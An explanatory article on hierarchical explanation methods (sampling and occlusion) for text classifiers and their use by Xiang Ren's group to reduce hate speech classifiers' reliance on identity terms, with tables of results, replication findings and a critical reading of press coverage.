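# Xiang Ren and collaborators on hierarchical explanations and debiasing hate speech classifiers

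## How can an explanation show which words and phrases a classifier relies on?

Xiang Ren is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. USC's page *Sean (Xiang) Ren* lists him as an associate professor, holder of the Andrew and Erna Viterbi Early Career Chair and head of the Intelligence and Knowledge Discovery (INK) lab. He was last author of two linked papers. In *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), Jin, Wei and colleagues developed a way to measure how much each word and phrase in a text contributes to a classifier's decision. Brendan Kennedy, Xisen Jin, Ren and others applied it to hate speech detection in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020).

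A text classifier is a program that scores a piece of text on each of several labels, such as "hate speech" and "not hate speech". Developers train it on examples that people have labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its scores match the labels. The most important model in both papers is BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. BERT first learns general patterns of language from a large amount of unlabelled text, and developers then fine-tune it on a smaller labelled set. It is accurate but hard to interpret, because the version in the 2019 paper passes each text through twelve layers and the numbers in them have no obvious meaning.

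The opacity matters because a classifier can reach the right answer for a bad reason. Collections of hate speech often come from places where hateful posts are common, so an identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "black") can appear mostly in hateful posts. Suppose 80 of every 100 training posts containing "Muslim" are hateful. A classifier that raises its hate score whenever the word appears will be right most of the time on that data, so training reinforces the association. In ordinary text, where most sentences with the word are harmless, the same association produces false positives, which are harmless texts labeled as hate speech.

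To catch this, developers need some way to tell what the classifier responds to. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's decision, computed afterwards from its inputs and outputs or from its internals. It usually consists of importance scores, which are numbers for how much each word pushes the model towards a label.

### The trouble with "not interesting"

Scores for single words are unreliable when words change each other's meaning. Jin and colleagues give the example of "not interesting". In an invented case, a film review classifier might give a blank text a positivity score of 0, "interesting" alone +2, "not" alone −0.5, and "not interesting" −1.5.

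Input occlusion, the simplest explanation method, blanks out a word and records how much the output changes. Blanking out "interesting" moves the score from −1.5 to −0.5, so the word contributed −1.0, even though it is plainly positive. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. They give "interesting" +0.5 and "not" −2.0. These values look more sensible and add up to −1.5, as they should, but a reader couldn't tell from them that the two words interact.

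What they did together is the surplus from combining them:

surplus = score(whole) − score(part 1) − score(part 2)

Here that is −1.5 − 2 − (−0.5) = −3. This −3 wasn't visible in the Shapley values because they split it evenly, adding −1.5 to each word's score. A hierarchical explanation shows it by arranging importance scores for words, phrases and longer spans in a tree, where the score changes from positive to negative when "not" joins "interesting". Word combinations matter in hate speech too. *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* notes that some words are offensive only in combination with the name of an ethnic group.

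Jin and colleagues argue that the scores in such a tree need two properties to be informative. They must be non-additive, which means that a phrase's score is not simply the sum of its words' scores. Otherwise every surplus would be zero. They must also be context independent, which means that a phrase keeps the same score whatever text surrounds it. The toy numbers show why context independence matters. Input occlusion gives "interesting" −1.0, "not" −3.5 and the whole phrase −1.5. The surplus formula then gives +3, which is the right size but has the wrong sign. Each word's score already contains the effect of the other word, so the subtraction removes the interaction twice.

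The leading hierarchical method at the time was contextual decomposition (CD), which James Murdoch, Peter Liu and Bin Yu published in 2018. It has non-additivity but fails on context independence. CD splits every internal value of the network into a part β that comes solely from the phrase and a part γ that involves the rest of the sentence. Where a layer only multiplies and adds, the split is clean. Where a layer applies a non-linear function σ, there is no clean split, and CD averages the effect of β with γ present and with γ absent. Leaving out the bias terms (constants that each layer adds), the rule is:

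β′ = ½[σ(β + γ) − σ(γ)] + ½[σ(β) − σ(0)]

The γ in the first bracket depends on the particular sentence the phrase appears in. If σ turns negative numbers into zero and β = 1, then neighbouring words that give γ = 1 produce β′ = 1, while neighbouring words that give γ = −1 halve the same phrase's score to β′ = 0.5. A 2019 extension, agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), drops γ from this step but divides each layer's bias between phrase and context in proportion to their sizes, so the phrase's score still depends on the context.

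### Sampling and occlusion

Jin and colleagues propose averaging out the effect of context. Their main algorithm, sampling and occlusion (SOC), repeats input occlusion with many sampled replacements for the neighbouring words.

Take the word "very" in "The film is very interesting". SOC removes the words next to "very" and has a language model, a program that predicts likely words, fill the gaps with plausible alternatives. It runs the classifier on the new sentence, runs it again with "very" blanked out by padding tokens, and subtracts the second output from the first. It then does the same with other sampled neighbours and averages the differences. For a phrase p in a text x, with K sampled sets of neighbours c₁ to c_K:

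φ(p, x) = (1/K) Σₖ [ s(x with neighbours cₖ) − s(x with neighbours cₖ and p blanked out) ]

Here φ is the importance score and s is the classifier's raw output for the label in question. The experiments use K = 20 samples and replace N = 10 words adjacent to the phrase. The language model is a small one the researchers trained on the classifier's training text.

The last step builds the tree. If a dataset supplies a grammatical parse of each sentence, SOC scores every phrase in the parse. Otherwise, it uses a clustering procedure from ACD that starts with single words and merges them into longer phrases. A related method, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), applies the same averaging inside the network. It keeps CD's split into β and γ, but averages the effect of β over many sampled contexts at each non-linear step. In one sentence from a relation extraction dataset, SCD's tree isolated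 the phrase "a sister" plus a person's name as the pattern behind the label "siblings", while CD's tree did not.

Context independence holds only approximately here, because words outside the window stay unchanged and influence the language model's replacements. *Extend and Explain* (2022) argues that if the language model is good, the sampled neighbours will resemble the original ones. In a damning review, for example, the replacements will tend to be damning too. A wide window weakens this objection but does not remove it. Jin and colleagues found that results improved as the window grew and then levelled off, which they attributed to distant words rarely interacting. Results were much worse when the window was filled with padding instead of sampled words.

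*Extend and Explain* also criticizes, with reason, the amount of computation required. With twenty samples, the classifier runs forty times for each phrase. A 19-word sentence with a two-way branching parse has 37 words and phrases to score, so one explanation takes nearly 1,500 runs.

### The 2019 experiments

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on BERT and on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time and here had far fewer layers. They used three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews and Yelp Polarity contains customer reviews, both labeled positive or negative. TACRED contains sentences labeled with the relation between two things they mention, such as a person and their employer.

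Nobody knows the true importance of a word inside BERT, so the researchers correlated each method's scores with two stand-ins. For words, they trained a linear model that ignores word order and used its weight for each word. For phrases, they used the human sentiment ratings that SST-2 supplies for every phrase in its parses, which they had kept out of the classifiers' training. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

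| Method | SST-2 BERT, words | SST-2 BERT, phrases | SST-2 LSTM, words | SST-2 LSTM, phrases | Yelp BERT, words | Yelp LSTM, words | TACRED BERT, words | TACRED LSTM, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input occlusion | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Direct Feed | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
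| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| Statistic | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

SOC's lead is clearest with BERT on SST-2, where it scores 0.63 for words and 0.66 for phrases. GradSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from the model's gradients, scores 0.51 and 0.60, and CD scores 0.23 and 0.31.

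SOC loses most of its advantage on LSTMs. Direct Feed, which gives the classifier the phrase alone and takes the output as the phrase's importance, ties with SOC on SST-2 phrases and beats it on Yelp. Statistic beats SOC on both Yelp models and on the TACRED LSTM, but it is close to SOC, since it uses the same formula with real sentences from the corpus in place of sampled ones. It does poorly on phrases because most long phrases never occur in the corpus a second time. With BERT on TACRED, plain input occlusion scores 0.76 without any sampling, against SOC's 0.80.

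The word test might favour methods that average out context, because it compares their scores with the weights of a linear model, which ignore context. The researchers also averaged every method's scores over all 2,210 SST-2 test sentences, which should help the context-bound methods catch up. With BERT, input occlusion rose only to 0.29 and GradSHAP to 0.54, while SOC stayed at 0.63. So this possible bias doesn't seem to explain SOC's lead with BERT.

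They also asked people to rank explanations from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) by how much each would make them trust the model. For BERT on SST-2, SOC ranked significantly above ACD (p < 0.05) and GradSHAP (p < 0.001). For the LSTM on TACRED, SCD ranked first, well ahead of CD and Direct Feed. These rankings measure how persuasive the explanations are, since a clear and sensible-looking tree would raise trust in a model whether or not the tree was correct.

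In the most telling experiment, reported in an appendix, Ren and collaborators trained an LSTM on the usual SST-2 sentences plus single words with their labels inverted, so that "good" by itself counted as negative. Accuracy did not change. Direct Feed's correlation with the linear weights fell to −0.38, because Direct Feed measures how the model handles isolated fragments, and the model now handled those differently from sentences. The correlations for SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases.

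### Plausible or faithful

Apart from that appendix, nearly all of this evidence measures how well explanations agree with something outside the model. Suppose a classifier marks a review as negative because it mentions a certain actor. A correct explanation would highlight the actor's name, but it would agree poorly with both human ratings and the weights of any sensible linear model. Researchers therefore distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with people, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does. The distinction is crucial when looking for bias, because the goal is to find reasons that people would not endorse.

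The explanation that best matches human judgment may not be the most faithful to the classifier. Ballestero Ribó (2025), in *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, compared three methods on a BERT hate speech classifier, using a dataset in which people had marked the words that justified each label. Integrated Directional Gradients, which Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) introduced in their paper of the same name to score groups of words, agreed best with the human markings. However, it was less faithful at the word level than the two older methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

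Integrated Gradients averages the model's gradients along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, object that the points on that line do not represent real text, so the gradients measured there may be unreliable. They propose a path that stays close to actual words. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that the faithfulness of Integrated Gradients depends at least on the task.

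SOC may have a similar problem, because a sentence with a long phrase replaced by padding is also unlike anything in the training data. Jin and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested sampling a replacement for the phrase as well, but found no evidence that it helped. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) builds a method on that idea, and acknowledges that no standard benchmark exists for deciding which explanation is better.

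### Later comparisons

SOC did well when other researchers repeated the same kind of test. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, introduced a rival method called Archipelago and tested it on SST with BERT. SOC scored 0.77 for words and 0.79 for phrases, behind Archipelago's 0.81 and 0.84 but ahead of every other method tested. These figures cover only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores, so they aren't comparable with the 2019 ones. The researchers criticized SOC for handling only runs of adjacent words and for not satisfying the basic axioms that they expect of an attribution method. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021), a review, adds that SOC scores phrases without detecting which words interact.

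SOC did less well in deletion tests, which are meant to measure faithfulness by removing the words that a method ranks highest and recording how far the probability of the predicted label falls. In *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions*, Lu, Ma and Zhang (2023) removed the top 20% of words. With BERT on SST-2, removing SOC's choices lowered the probability by 0.076, compared with 0.065 for HEDGE (a hierarchical method from 2020 that splits a sentence from the top down), 0.106 for Archipelago, and between 0.148 and 0.193 for their own method, depending on how it sampled. Across the four pairings of dataset and model, SOC beat HEDGE on two and lost to it on the other two. Lu and colleagues suggest that SOC can give different scores to equally important words, which would distort its ranking.

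Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, report a wider gap. On the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, the average fall was 0.110 for SOC, 0.111 for HEDGE and 0.328 for their own method, which builds its trees in a curved geometric space and can join words that are not adjacent. They also describe it as twice as fast as SOC, though their timing table has no row for SOC. Their method may lead partly because it ranks words largely by how much the output drops when each one is removed, which is close to what the test measures.

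Deletion tests also differ from SOC in that they measure the effect of one word in one sentence, while SOC deliberately averages over many sentences. Jin and colleagues call SOC closer to a "global" explanation. Lu and colleagues tested only the single-word scores at the bottom of SOC's tree, not its phrase scores. Even so, someone who wants to know why a classifier flagged a particular post has reason to prefer a method that does well on deletion tests. An average over contexts is a more natural measure of a general pattern, such as a high hate score for "Muslim" in almost any sentence.

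The 2024 comparison appears to be the latest to include SOC, though *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) had already left it out. That paper compares its method with ACD and HEDGE, and finds that neither is clearly better than leaving out one word at a time. Research has since moved towards models that generate text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces how a prompt influences each step of a model's written reasoning, including the influence that passes through earlier steps. Negation, the original puzzle, is now studied through causal experiments inside the network. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) locates most of its effect in layers four to six of a small language model. Word scores for hate speech are still used in *DMDIntel* (2026), which explains Llama and Qwen models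 and compares its method with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simple statistical method.

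## How was the method used to reduce reliance on identity terms, and how well did it work?

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and their co-authors used SOC scores to show that hate speech classifiers relied on identity terms, then built those scores into training to reduce that reliance.

In the paper's examples, a fine-tuned BERT classifier flagged a Gab post that called black people the most backward race in the world, but it also wrongly flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that was "black against black".

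### The data

The larger of the two training sets was the Gab Hate Corpus, a random sample of 27,655 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech and a large far-right following. At least three annotators labelled each post (Kennedy, Atari, Davani and colleagues, 2022, *Introducing the Gab Hate Corpus*). Ren and collaborators counted a post as hateful if it was labelled "human degradation" or "calls for violence". Of the 24,353 training posts, 2,027 were hateful, about 8%. The share was higher in the test set, at 372 of 1,586 posts, or about 23%, probably because they sampled it to cover different kinds of target group. To offset the imbalance in training, they made each hateful post count ten times as much as a non-hateful one.

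The second set came from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. For *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum*, de Gibert, Perez and colleagues (2018) had annotators label individual sentences, with the option of reading the surrounding text first, so some labels may rest on text that a classifier never receives. The 2020 experiments used 7,896 of these sentences for training (1,059 hateful) and 1,998 for testing (246 hateful). The researchers chose both collections because they contain hateful rhetoric as well as slurs, and slurs alone are easy to detect.

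Neither collection resembles ordinary text, so the researchers added a third set, used only for testing, of 12,500 New York Times items balanced across 25 identity terms. They assumed that none was hateful, apart from quotations, and did not label the items individually. Accuracy on this set is therefore one minus the false positive rate. For classifiers trained on Stormfront, they used a 5,000-item version covering ten of the terms.

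### Finding the bias

The 25 terms came from a much simpler classifier than BERT. The researchers trained a linear model on the Gab posts. From the words that counted most towards "hate", they picked out by hand those that identify a group in some way:

- muslim, muslims, islam, islamic, allah, jew, jews, jewish, religion
- black, blacks, white, whites, brown, africans, mexican, race
- gay, lesbian, homosexual, homosexuality, transgender, woman, women
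- democat (apparently a misspelling of "democrat")

The list reflects one sample of one website. It includes "mexican" but not "chinese", and "lesbian" but not "bisexual". The ten Stormfront terms are those that also ranked high in a linear model trained on that forum: jew, jews, jewish, black, blacks, brown, mexican, muslim, islam and homosexual.

BERT has no fixed weight per word to inspect, so the researchers averaged each word's SOC score over the Gab test set. Many of the 20 highest-scoring words were slurs, but the list also included "jews", "islam", "muslim", "mexican", "homosexuality", "mosques" and "muhammad". It even included "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which are unrelated to hate but start with the same letters as the top-ranked word, a racial slur. BERT breaks rare words into fragments, so these words may have scored high because they share a fragment with the slur.

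Because of this reliance, BERT trained on Gab wrongly flagged about 22% of the New York Times items (nearly 2,800) as hate speech.

An obvious remedy is word removal, which means deleting the identity terms from both training and test text. The researchers first tried this on the linear model, deleting random subsets of the list. As they deleted more terms, false positives on news text fell, but so did performance on Gab. Deleting all 25 terms raised news accuracy from 75.6% to 89.7% and lowered F1 on Gab from 59.6 to 53.4. The target is often part of what makes a text hateful, so without the group's name, a post that calls a people backward is hard to distinguish from one that calls a tax policy backward.

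### Penalizing the explanation

The researchers' alternative was to leave the words in and change what training optimizes. Training normally reduces a classification loss L′, which is high when the model gives wrong labels. They added a second term:

L = L′ + α Σ φ(w)²

The sum runs over the identity terms w in a training text, φ(w) is each term's SOC score, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Squaring penalizes negative scores as much as positive scores of the same size. Since φ is an average of differences between classifier outputs, the gradient method that reduces L′ can also reduce the penalty. To save time, the researchers used five samples and a five-word window during training, instead of the 20 samples and 20-word window they used for analysis. They also tried the penalty with plain input occlusion, which needs no sampling.

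It isn't obvious why this should work better than deletion. If training pushes a term's importance to zero, the classifier might simply ignore the term. A toy example with invented numbers and a simplified sampler shows how SOC can avoid that. Suppose a classifier computes its hate score by adding

- a, if the text contains an identity term
- b, if it contains a hostile word
- c, if it contains both.

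The classifier needs c to treat "backward" as worse when it describes a people than when it describes a tax policy.

Suppose an identity term adds a to the classifier's score, a hostile word adds b, and their interaction adds c. Under input occlusion, the identity term's importance score is a in neutral text and (a + b + c) − b = a + c in hostile text. Both are zero only if a and c are zero, so a strong enough penalty on these scores removes the interaction along with the bias. The identity term then has no effect, and the hostile word has the same effect whoever it describes.

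With SOC, suppose a share q of the sampled contexts is hostile, whatever the original sentence was. The score is then

φ = (1 − q) × a + q × (a + c) = a + qc

Now only one quantity has to be zero, so c can remain nonzero. If c = 3 and q = 0.1, the penalty is zero at a = −0.3. The identity term then lowers the score of neutral text by 0.3 but still adds −0.3 + 3 = 2.7 to the score of hostile text.

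In practice, the language model of Jin and colleagues will tend to give hostile sentences more hostile replacements, as with the damning review earlier. If q were 0.05 for neutral text and 0.3 for hostile text, a + 0.05c and a + 0.3c could both be zero only when c is zero, as with input occlusion. But with equal numbers of neutral and hostile sentences and the best choice of a, the pressure on c would be one sixteenth as strong as with input occlusion. The researchers offer the survival of context only as a possible explanation for their results.

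### Results on Gab

The table gives averages over ten training runs, in percent, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign. The news columns show accuracy on the New York Times test.

| Method | Gab precision | Gab recall | Gab F1 | News, trained on Gab | Stormfront F1 | News, trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 2.9 | 92.3 ± 4.1 |
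| Word removal | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 ± 3.1 | 89.8 ± 3.8 | 54.6 ± 1.7 | 92.5 ± 3.4 |
| Input occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.6 | 69.7 | 64.1 ± 3.2 | 89.4 ± 4.3 | 53.8 ± 1.3 | 95.4 ± 2.3 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 ± 1.3 | 83.2 ± 5.0 | 55.6 ± 1.1 | 93.9 ± 3.6 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 ± 2.5 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 55.0 ± 1.1 | 95.4 ± 2.0 |

The abstract of *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* claims fewer false positives on outside data while "maintaining and in cases improving" performance on the original kind of data. That claim is fair, but the best F1 and the best news accuracy come from different models. The weak SOC penalty (α = 0.1) gives the highest F1 but removes only about a quarter of the false positives on news. The strong penalty (α = 1.0) removes more than half of them but scores 1.2 F1 points below plain BERT, a difference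 small enough to be due to chance.

The strong penalty has no real advantage over word removal on news, where the two differ by 0.3 points, far less than the spread between runs. It does lead by 3.2 points in F1. The paper reports no significance tests, but a rough calculation from the spreads puts this lead at about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. The lead comes from higher recall, since the strong penalty catches about 69% of the hateful Gab posts and word removal about 60%, a difference of some 35 posts in the test set.

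The evidence for SOC over plain input occlusion is weaker. The model with the strong SOC penalty scores 2.5 F1 points higher than the one with the occlusion penalty, a difference of about two standard errors, at nearly the same news accuracy. However, the researchers report only one strength for the occlusion penalty, and a weaker one might have narrowed the gap. The occlusion model also has the lowest precision and highest recall in the table. A classifier that flags hostile words regardless of whom they describe, as in the toy example, would show this pattern, but the experiments don't directly test that explanation.

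The news test is a weak measure of success because it contains no hate speech, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100%. The strong SOC penalty didn't succeed that way, since its recall on Gab rose slightly, but its precision there fell. The average scores imply that plain BERT wrongly flagged roughly 107 of the 1,214 harmless Gab test posts, and BERT with the strong penalty roughly 143. False positives fell by more than half on news but seem to have risen by about a third on Gab posts.

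The published figures don't separate Gab posts that contain identity terms from the rest, so these extra errors may have little to do with those terms. Still, a moderation system would mostly handle harmless social media posts that mention a group, and neither test measures performance on those posts alone.

### Stormfront and transfer between datasets

Stormfront left less room for improvement, since plain BERT already scored 92.3% on that dataset's version of the news test. The strong SOC penalty raised this to 95.4% and kept F1 within half a point of plain BERT's. Input occlusion did equally well on news, but its F1 was about a point lower than SOC's.

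Oddly, removing the ten terms barely changed the news result (92.5%). Removal should have helped if those terms had caused most of the false positives. The remaining errors presumably came from other words, and it is unclear why a penalty on the ten terms reduced them.

The researchers also trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on the other. If the penalty made classifiers learn a more general idea of hate speech, it should improve performance in both directions, but it did so in only one.

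| Method | Trained on Gab, tested on Stormfront (F1) | Trained on Stormfront, tested on Gab (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 42.8 ± 1.2 | 53.8 ± 5.5 |
| Word removal | 39.1 ± 1.3 | 55.3 ± 4.0 |
| Input occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 40.6 ± 1.6 | 56.9 ± 1.8 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 41.9 ± 1.0 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | 39.2 ± 2.7 | 56.8 ± 3.9 |

When the classifiers were trained on Gab and tested on Stormfront, every remedy did worse than plain BERT, and the strong SOC penalty did about as badly as word removal. With the datasets swapped, every remedy did better than plain BERT, but plain BERT's scores varied so much between runs that the gains are uncertain.

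### Did the classifier learn better reasons?

The researchers also measured how the penalty changed BERT's ranking of words by average SOC score. "Muslim" fell 1,855 places, "homosexuality" 1,368, "islam" 882 and "jews" 773, while "mexican" fell only 51. These drops are weak evidence that the method worked, because the penalty acts on the same scores used to rank the words.

The words that rose are more informative, since the penalty did not apply to them directly. "Infection" climbed 2,556 places into the top 20, "destroys" 1,448, "poisoned" 357 and "blamed" 294. The researchers take this as evidence that the model had learned from the context around identity terms, and such words fit the way dehumanizing posts describe people. But the biggest climber in the new top 20, which also included "ought" and "alive", was "stayed", up 5,606 places. It is hard to see these three words as signs of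 hatred. Some words outside the list also lost importance, including "mosques", "muhammad" and two forms of an anti-Jewish slur. The slur fell only 90 places in one form and 190 in the other, but it should not have lost importance in a hate speech classifier at all.

The paper also shows explanations of individual predictions. Both models correctly flagged one Gab post, but the researchers judge that only the penalized model did so for the right reasons. The examples illustrate the method's effect, but a few chosen cases can't show how often it occurs.

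### Costs and limits

One pass through the Gab training data took about 5 minutes with plain BERT, 12.6 with the input occlusion penalty and 19.6 with SOC. SOC therefore took roughly four times as long as plain BERT, but memory use rose by only 7%. The researchers contrast this with an earlier explanation penalty by Frederick Liu and Besim Avci, which reportedly multiplied training time by thirty even on a small network, because it required gradients of gradients. The extra computation is needed only during training, since the finished classifier does not need to compute explanations.

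The researchers acknowledge the penalty's limits. They cite a Gab post that repeats Donald Trump's insult to Haiti, El Salvador and Africa and adds that he was telling the truth. To recognize the prejudice in this post, a classifier needs background knowledge and has to connect two sentences. They describe the penalized models as sensitive to context only "to a degree". They also left testing other language models, datasets and lists of identity terms to future work. Testing other lists matters a good deal because the penalty directly protects only the words on the list.

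### What Ren has said about the work

In a USC news article, *Context Reduces Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection Algorithms* (Dawson, 2020), Ren said the aim was for a model to notice identity terms but "match them with the right context", which is almost the same wording as in the paper. He said that a model trained on an imbalanced dataset "starts picking up weird patterns and blocking users inappropriately".

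*Reframing Content Moderation*, a 2026 seminar abstract from Cardiff NLP, similarly attributes models' reliance on group identifiers to training on labelled examples alone. It proposes training models on the policy guidelines that human moderators follow.

Ren later addressed the subject more generally. In 2021, USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, reported that he had spoken at two Los Angeles high schools about using AI to detect hate speech, and quoted him as saying he wanted students to be excited about careers in the field. That December, the INK Lab announced that he would start a collaborative project on reducing bias in language models, supported by a Facebook research award.

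The press coverage made the 2020 result sound broader than it was. Near the start, Dawson's article cites an earlier study in which classifiers labelled tweets by African Americans "offensive" about one and a half times as often as other tweets. That study concerned who wrote the tweets, but the USC experiments varied how classifiers treat certain words and never measured authors' race. In the same article, Kennedy more modestly called the work "incremental progress".

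Dawson also wrote that the new model distinguished hate from non-hate with 90% accuracy, up from 77%, and Digital Trends' *Human moderators can't stop online hate speech alone* (2020) repeated the 90% figure in similar terms. Those scores come from the New York Times test, which contained no hate speech. On the Gab test set, which has both kinds of text, the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 85% for plain BERT and 84% for the model that scored 90% on news.

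## Did the results hold when the method was repeated and tried elsewhere?

### The 2021 replication

Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the hate speech experiments for the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers rerun published machine learning papers. They worked largely from the original code and emailed one of the original researchers about details. Their study is therefore a better test of whether the published numbers can be reproduced than of whether someone could rebuild the method from scratch.

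| Method | Gab recall | Gab F1 | News, trained on Gab | Stormfront F1 | News, trained on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 57.7 | 60.1 ± 7.1 | 70.5 ± 4.7 | 56.5 ± 1.7 | 91.9 ± 2.6 |
| Word removal | 56.0 | 57.8 ± 3.6 | 84.4 ± 3.2 | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 93.5 ± 3.2 |
| Input occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 60.3 | 56.5 ± 7.2 | 90.2 ± 1.1 | 55.2 ± 3.4 | 92.6 ± 4.7 |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 66.2 | 64.2 ± 3.4 | 74.6 ± 5.7 | not run | not run |
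| SOC penalty, α = 1.0 | not run | not run | not run | 56.9 ± 4.5 | 90.9 ± 2.8 |

On Gab, the SOC penalty again beat plain BERT on both F1 and news accuracy, but every F1 and news score except the input occlusion model's news accuracy was five to nine points below the published one. On news text, word removal scored about ten points higher than SOC, and input occlusion almost sixteen points higher. These gaps exaggerate SOC's disadvantage, because Purohit and colleagues reran only the weak penalty on this dataset, not the strong one, which had matched word removal in 2020.

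They did run the strong penalty on Stormfront, but the gain on news disappeared. SOC scored 90.9% and plain BERT 91.9%, whereas SOC was about three points ahead in the original paper. F1 stayed level, as before.

The replicators' verdicts don't fit their own table well. They counted the Stormfront claim as reproduced, but not the claim that SOC's main advantage over word removal on Gab is higher recall. Yet their SOC model caught 66% of the hateful posts, compared with 56% for word removal. That gap is slightly wider than the one in 2020, and precision differed by less than three points between the two methods. The replicators seem to have rejected the claim because the absolute scores were lower than in 2020.

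The table also contains at least one error. An average of F1 scores can't exceed the F1 calculated from the average precision and average recall. For input occlusion on Gab, that maximum is 54.6, but the reported F1 is 56.5. Purohit and colleagues also describe the figures as averages over ten runs, but say they lacked the time to run the SOC model several times. So the replication roughly supports the F1 ranking on Gab, but the exact margins deserve little trust.

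They also tried the method on a new dataset of Twitter posts, with 6,555 for training (780 hateful) and 1,634 for testing (196 hateful). The penalties appeared to work very well. F1 was 51.6 for plain BERT, 49.4 for word removal, 66.4 for the strong SOC penalty and 69.1 for input occlusion. Nearly all the gain came from precision, which rose from 49% to 81% with SOC and 85% with input occlusion.

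The jump in precision is hard to credit to less reliance on identity terms. If those terms had caused plain BERT's false positives, deleting them should have raised precision too, but it did so by only about one point. Some other difference between the training runs may explain the jump. Purohit and colleagues report no news accuracy for the Twitter models, so there is no direct measure of their bias.

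### Does the effect survive retraining?

Anyone who wants a less biased classifier for a new platform would have to repeat the whole procedure, including the word list, the penalty and the bias tests. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (October 2020) asked whether doing it once could be enough in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, which appeared at a conference in 2021. Kennedy was a co-author, and Ren was again the last author.

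The researchers first fine-tune RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on one dataset with a bias penalty. They then replace the final layer, which turns the network's internal representation of a text into a label, and train the whole network on another dataset without the penalty. If the first round of training has a lasting effect, the resulting model should be less biased than one fine-tuned only on the second dataset.

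The penalty here was the input occlusion version, not SOC. Besides a larger news test of 25,000 sentences, the researchers used 77,000 artificial sentences, made by inserting identity terms into fixed hateful and harmless templates. For these they calculated a disparity:

disparity = Σ_z | FPR_z − FPR_overall |

FPR_z is the false positive rate on sentences containing the identity term z. A disparity of zero means the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences equally often no matter which group they mention. Jin and colleagues consider the template test their most reliable measure because of its size.

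| Training | Gab F1 | Gab, template disparity | Gab, news accuracy | Stormfront F1 | Stormfront, template disparity | Stormfront, news accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, no penalty | 49.6 | 20.0 ± 5.7 | 72.1 ± 7.3 | 53.7 | 11.5 ± 5.1 | 73.1 ± 10 |
| One stage, with penalty | 43.4 | 4.2 ± 1.6 | 81.2 ± 11 | 51.5 | 3.8 ± 0.4 | 83.7 ± 8.0 |
| Transfer from the other dataset, no penalty | 47.8 | 14.0 ± 0.8 | 66.7 ± 10.6 | 55.8 | 8.3 ± 2.5 | 77.0 ± 1.1 |
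| Transfer from the other dataset, penalty in first stage | 49.9 | 12.2 ± 3.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 | 56.4 | 6.9 ± 1.1 | 81.2 ± 1.1 |

These scores aren't comparable with those of the earlier hate speech paper, because the base model and the cutoff for calling a text hateful are different. Within the table, the direct penalty reduces disparity by far the most. On Gab it also lowers F1 by six points, a larger drop than the same penalty caused in 2020.

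Transfer from Stormfront to Gab preserved F1 and cut disparity from 20.0 to 12.2. Training on Stormfront first without the penalty lowered disparity to 14.0, so most of the cut was not due to the penalty. The remaining 1.8 points are smaller than the spread between runs. The news test looks better for the method (75.3% against 66.7%), but its results are even noisier.

A simpler experiment gives clearer evidence. The researchers split the Gab data in half and used one half for each stage. The disparity was 10.0 with the penalty and 17.7 without it, and news accuracy was 81.4% with it and 75.4% without. The effect therefore persists after further training on the same kind of data, but less strongly after training on a different kind.

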